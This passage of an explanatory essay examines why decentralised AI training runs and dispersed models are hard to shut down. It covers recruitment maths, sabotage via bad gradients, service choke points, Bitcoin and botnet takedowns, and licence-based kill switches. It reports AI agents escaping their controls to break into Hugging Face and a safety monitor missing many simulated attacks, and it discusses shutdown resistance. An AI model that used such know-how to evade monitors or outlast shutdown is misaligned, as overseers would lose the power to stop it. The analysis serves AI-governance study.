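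### Recruitment and repair

An open network can also replace the nodes it loses, and it shrinks only while nodes leave faster than others join. Suppose ten nodes join each day and 10% leave, which keeps the network at 100. If an authority raises the daily loss to 50%, the network falls to 60 nodes after one day and 40 after two, but it never reaches zero. It settles at

nodes = arrivals per day / share leaving per day

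which is 10 / 0.5 = 20. To finish the job, the authority must also stop new nodes from joining, or remove the old ones before newcomers can copy what they hold. Downloading Covenant-72B at 500 megabits a second takes about 38 minutes, and downloading a twentieth of it takes less than two. A shutdown that takes a day leaves plenty of time for both.

According to Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B's organisers adjusted the rewards so that slightly more people took part than each round could use. They wanted someone to be able to step in quickly whenever a contributor left.

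The features engineers add to keep a run going when machines break down also keep it going when a court orders some machines shut off. The synchroniser in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* leaves out any learner that stops reporting, which kept simulated runs with eight learners active at least 99% of the time. If an authority shut down seven of the eight, a synchroniser with a quorum of one would continue with the last. The 16-edge resistor network also relearned its task after losing nearly a third of its edges.

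Stopping the synchroniser would not end training either, at least in the published algorithm. The learners never wait for it, and they finish only when a shared step count reaches the planned total. Because the synchroniser updates that count, each learner would keep training its own copy of the model indefinitely without it. Google can still end training by switching off the machines, since it owns them. A network with many owners that used the same design would need a separate stop instruction, and the owners would have to be willing to obey it.

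### The no-off problem

Long considers this the main risk of decentralised AI. A few people can cut the power to a company's servers, but a model on a network with many owners keeps running as long as enough nodes remain to hold it. Stopping it requires the participants to withdraw their machines at about the same time. Long adds that a model that can influence people could attract new machines, even without being self-aware.

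Paying participants makes them less likely to withdraw together. Those who own shares in a valuable model lose income if they leave, and outsiders have to turn down the chance to earn by joining. The problem gets worse if the network divides a fixed sum among its members. If 100 nodes share $1,200 a day, each earns $12. If 90 leave, the other ten earn $120 each, so the reward for staying rises as more nodes leave.

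Long suggests that, as a last resort, outsiders who thought a training run dangerous could keep joining it and sending bad gradients until they ruined the model. In the earlier example of deposits, contributors earned $12 per piece of work and checkers recomputed 5% of the pieces. With a deposit of $1,000, a saboteur who did no real computing would lose about $39 per contribution on average. At Covenant-72B's pace, supplying 11 of 20 updates in every round for a day would take about 750 contributions and cost roughly $29,000, which any government could afford.

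However, sabotage can only work as a brake when checking is weak. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL mainly to prevent this kind of disruption, and in the test described earlier an attack barely changed the final loss. Better protection against vandals therefore also makes a dangerous run harder to disrupt. Sabotage also leaves earlier saved versions of the model intact.

Long writes that if checking became nearly perfect, physical measures such as disrupting communications might be the only option left. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined three last resorts against an AI that had spread worldwide. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000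 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field inside it tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

The other options are to shut down the Internet and to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer expects an Internet shutdown to disrupt essential services and still be incomplete, because data can take many routes. The hunting programs are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

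Cutting communications would stop a divided model once the nodes holding its pieces lost contact. Whole copies would keep running wherever they had power, but they could no longer train together or serve distant users.

### Does decentralisation still lower the overall risk?

Long still favors dispersed systems, despite the problem of having no off switch. The few people who can switch off a company's model can also decide what it tells everyone else. For example, Long argues that if most students learn from a handful of AI tutors whose designs are secret, the companies behind them will shape how those students see the world. Long also expects the benefits described earlier, including public training methods, shared control over changes and less racing between companies.

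The benefits this argument describes mostly come before an off switch is needed. Public data and shared votes may make people less likely to build a dangerous model, and more likely to notice if they have. They would still have to stop it, and the people voting on whether to do so would be the ones earning money from it. Unextractability, which Long values as a protection against misuse, adds to the problem because it also prevents anyone from disabling the weights. Kryś and colleagues report that the decentralised AI community recognises the no-off problem but has no clear solution.

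The claim that overall risk falls is a judgement, because Long doesn't estimate the size of either risk. It may well be right for today's decentralised models, since they are far behind the frontier and an unstoppable Covenant-72B would add little to what other open models already make possible. The claim becomes much harder to defend if such networks catch up.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual arguments that AI resisting shutdown would lead to existential catastrophe need substantial extra assumptions and evidence. Thorstad also objects that attempts to solve the shutdown problem have produced technical methods that greatly reduce model performance. Long's version needs fewer assumptions to show that stopping a model would be hard, because the model need not malfunction or resist if its owners want to keep earning money from it. But showing that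 a model is hard to stop does not show that it would cause a catastrophe, and that further claim still needs the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for.

### Points of control in real training runs

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that peer-to-peer training leaves regulators with no single point of control. This would be true of a network with no central services, but the large peer-to-peer training runs so far have relied on several.

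| Service | Example | What happens if it stops | How participants could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchroniser | Decoupled DiLoCo | Learners no longer share what they learn | Set up another |
| Validator | Covenant-72B | Nobody selects the updates for each round | Agree on a new validator |
| Storage | Covenant-72B, which used Cloudflare | Contributors can't exchange updates | Move to another company |
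| Ledger | Covenant-72B, which used Bittensor | Registration and payments stop | Use another ledger, or work unpaid |
| Software updates | Any network whose nodes install them automatically | No new versions arrive | Keep using the old version |

The quickest way for an outsider to interrupt Covenant-72B's training was probably to cut off its storage. Each contributor shared updates with the others through a Cloudflare account, so closing the accounts would have stopped the exchange by the next round. The contributors could have moved elsewhere, though perhaps only with the organisers' help.

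Unlike the other services, software updates are useful in a shutdown mainly for sending a command. Whoever controls them could release a version that switches every node off. Decentralised projects can include such a function. Ooki DAO's token-holders, for example, controlled keys that could suspend trading. However, a thief with the update keys could send any command to every node, and contributors who expected a shutdown could refuse the update.

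These controls work on training and on shared services, so they would not affect someone who runs the finished Covenant-72B on their own machines. To reach such machines directly, authorities would first have to know where they are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that both inspection and shutdown depend on this knowledge. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking Internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or having intelligence agencies do the search, but accepts that competent operators might hide the transfers from the providers.

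### What Bitcoin and botnets suggest

Bitcoin is the best-known test of a government's power over a network that pays its participants. Its miners earn coins by running specialised computers, and anyone can join. In May 2021 China announced a crackdown on mining. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that the country had 46% of the world's mining power in April and almost none by July. The network's total speed fell from roughly 180 to 90 quintillion calculations a second, but recovered by the end of the year.

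Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks. In early July it made mining some 28% easier, so the remaining miners earned more coins with the same equipment. Many Chinese miners moved their machines abroad. Others apparently hid theirs, since the Cambridge researchers estimated that China again had about a fifth of all Bitcoin mining by September. Long cites a figure of 17 gigawatts for Bitcoin mining's average power use in 2022, about 70 times what 350,000 H100 processors draw at full power.

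Bitcoin's recovery is strong evidence that people will rebuild a network after a partial shutdown if they are paid to, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Only one large country imposed the ban, and the miners could move elsewhere. Miners also work almost independently, whereas machines that train a model must keep exchanging large updates. Recovering from a similar ban by every country with many advanced chips would be much harder, and even Bitcoin took months.

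Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, ended mining in September 2022 even though its network has no single owner. A software update replaced mining with a method that uses over 99% less energy. The miners lost their income from Ethereum but could not prevent the change, because most other participants supported it. The developers had spent years preparing, so the case is encouraging evidence that such a network can make planned changes, but little evidence that it could be stopped in an emergency.

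Botnets are networks of infected computers that criminals control, and in peer-to-peer botnets the machines pass commands to one another. In June 2014, police forces and security companies took control of one called Gameover Zeus, which the FBI estimated had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. They gave the machines false lists of peers that directed them to investigators' servers, and blocked the botnet's backup web addresses. The US Justice Department reported in July that the criminals had not regained control, although the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%.

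In 2011, Microsoft disabled a version of Kelihos, another peer-to-peer botnet, that included about 41,000 computers. Security companies disabled its successor, which had more than 100,000, in 2012. New versions kept appearing until police arrested the operator, Peter Levashov, in 2017.

Investigators can therefore stop a dispersed network without removing most of its nodes if the nodes depend on messages that outsiders can imitate. This could work against an AI model divided across machines that do little to verify messages, but not against whole copies of a model, which need no messages to run. The owners of infected computers also had good reason to want the malware removed, unlike volunteers who have chosen to host a model.

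### Stopping materials, molecules and microscopic machines

The physical networks built so far are in laboratories, where someone can switch them off. What each network retains after being switched off depends on how it stores what it has learned.

| System | How to stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor network | Cut the power | Learned voltages, which soon leak away |
| Grid of memristors | Cut the power | All the learned settings |
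| DNA mixture | Let the reactions run out, or destroy the strands with enzymes | Spent or broken strands |
| Microscopic robots | Turn off the lamp that powers them | The robots, probably without their programs |

Cutting the power to a transistor network stops it, and it soon cannot be restarted unless someone has recorded the voltages. A memristor grid can continue where it stopped when power returns. A DNA network needs its molecules close together, so a spill would almost stop it.

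Lassiter and colleagues built robots that receive their programs from a lamp. Turning off that lamp would not stop robots that already have their instructions. An operator could use the robots' shared passcode to load a program that does nothing, but only into robots that the light reaches.

Turning off the power may work less well outdoors than in a laboratory, because sunlight could also power the robots. The laboratory lamp supplies about 600 watts per square metre, and full sunlight supplies about 1,000. The University of Michigan's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025) says the robots can operate for months, so released robots might restart each morning if they stayed in suitable liquid and someone had found a way to preserve their programs. Today's robots could do little harm if this happened, but controlling the light would not be a dependable way to shut down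 more capable ones on its own.

Designers of molecular machines have proposed a stricter arrangement called the broadcast architecture, in which the machines do not store a plan. A central computer transmits each instruction as the machines need it, and they stop when the signal stops. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the idea in molecular manufacturing to Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which suggested sending the instructions as changes in pressure. Freitas and Merkle compare the architecture to a living cell, where the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

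Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" because no machine can function by itself. They would combine it with the "vitamin architecture", in which the machines also need parts or energy that they cannot make. They describe robotic arms that build more arms, doubling from one to two to four and so on. Each doubling needs ready-made parts, outside power and control signals, so an operator could stop the growth by withholding any of them. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-moving machines that copy themselves, and that such machines should be illegal.

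Nobody has built a molecular factory of this kind, so its safety is untested. The design offers no protection against the person who controls the transmitter, or against someone who builds another one. It is also a limited model for dispersed AI, because one central computer holds the plans and makes the decisions for all the machines.

### Designs that stop by default

Digital systems could also be designed to stop unless someone acts to keep them running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, for AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. A hidden chip would stop when its licence expired, so an authority would not have to reach it. Versions of the technology exist, but it would have to withstand skilled attackers, and countries with access to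 advanced chips would have to ensure that all such chips included it.

A short licence stops a dangerous system quickly, but it must be renewed more often, which creates more chances for an accidental shutdown. The table is based on the assumption that one renewal in a thousand fails by mistake.

| Licence lasts | Longest wait after a refusal | Chance of an accidental stop within a year |
|---|---|---|
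| One hour | One hour | Almost 100% |
| One day | One day | 31% |
| One week | One week | 5% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1% |

Chips could request renewal several times before the licence ran out, which would make isolated failures almost harmless. Repeated requests would not help if the licensing authority itself went offline for longer than a licence lasts. Every chip that depended on it would then stop, including those in hospitals and power companies. An attacker might cause such a failure, and a government that controlled the licences could withhold renewals from a critic or a rival country.

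Dividing a key among several parties makes it harder for any one of them to abuse it. Suppose five organisations each hold part of the key that renews a system's licence. If renewal takes all five parts, any one organisation can stop the system, whether on principle, under pressure or by accident. If each is out of contact 5% of the time, independently of the others, 23% of renewals fail unintentionally. If any three parts are enough, only about 0.1% fail, but three organisations must then refuse in order to shut the system down deliberately. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent, which Covenant AI's founder disputed in the case of Bittensor.

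If a model is divided into pieces, an independent organisation could host every copy of one piece and stop the model by switching off its own machines. This would need no special chips. But a fire or software fault at the organisation could also destroy the model, and any backup kept elsewhere to prevent that would give someone else a way to restart it.

Companies have begun to use similar defaults inside their own systems. OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, when a monitor raises an alarm, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The rule will also stop some harmless work when staff can't decide in time.

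A pause that depends on an alarm won't happen if the monitor misses the attack. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. With a renewal requirement, the system stops even if nobody has noticed anything wrong, unless someone renews it out of habit.

Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work and can stop anything from a single request to a company's whole account. This works for agents that rely on accounts the company controls, but it would have no effect on a model running on a volunteer's computer.

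Expiry dates written into a model's software have the same limit. Anyone who has a complete copy of the model and can edit the program that runs it can delete the check. A licence enforced by the chip is much harder to remove, but it would not apply to the millions of advanced chips already in use. A copy of the model could run on those chips for as long as they lasted.
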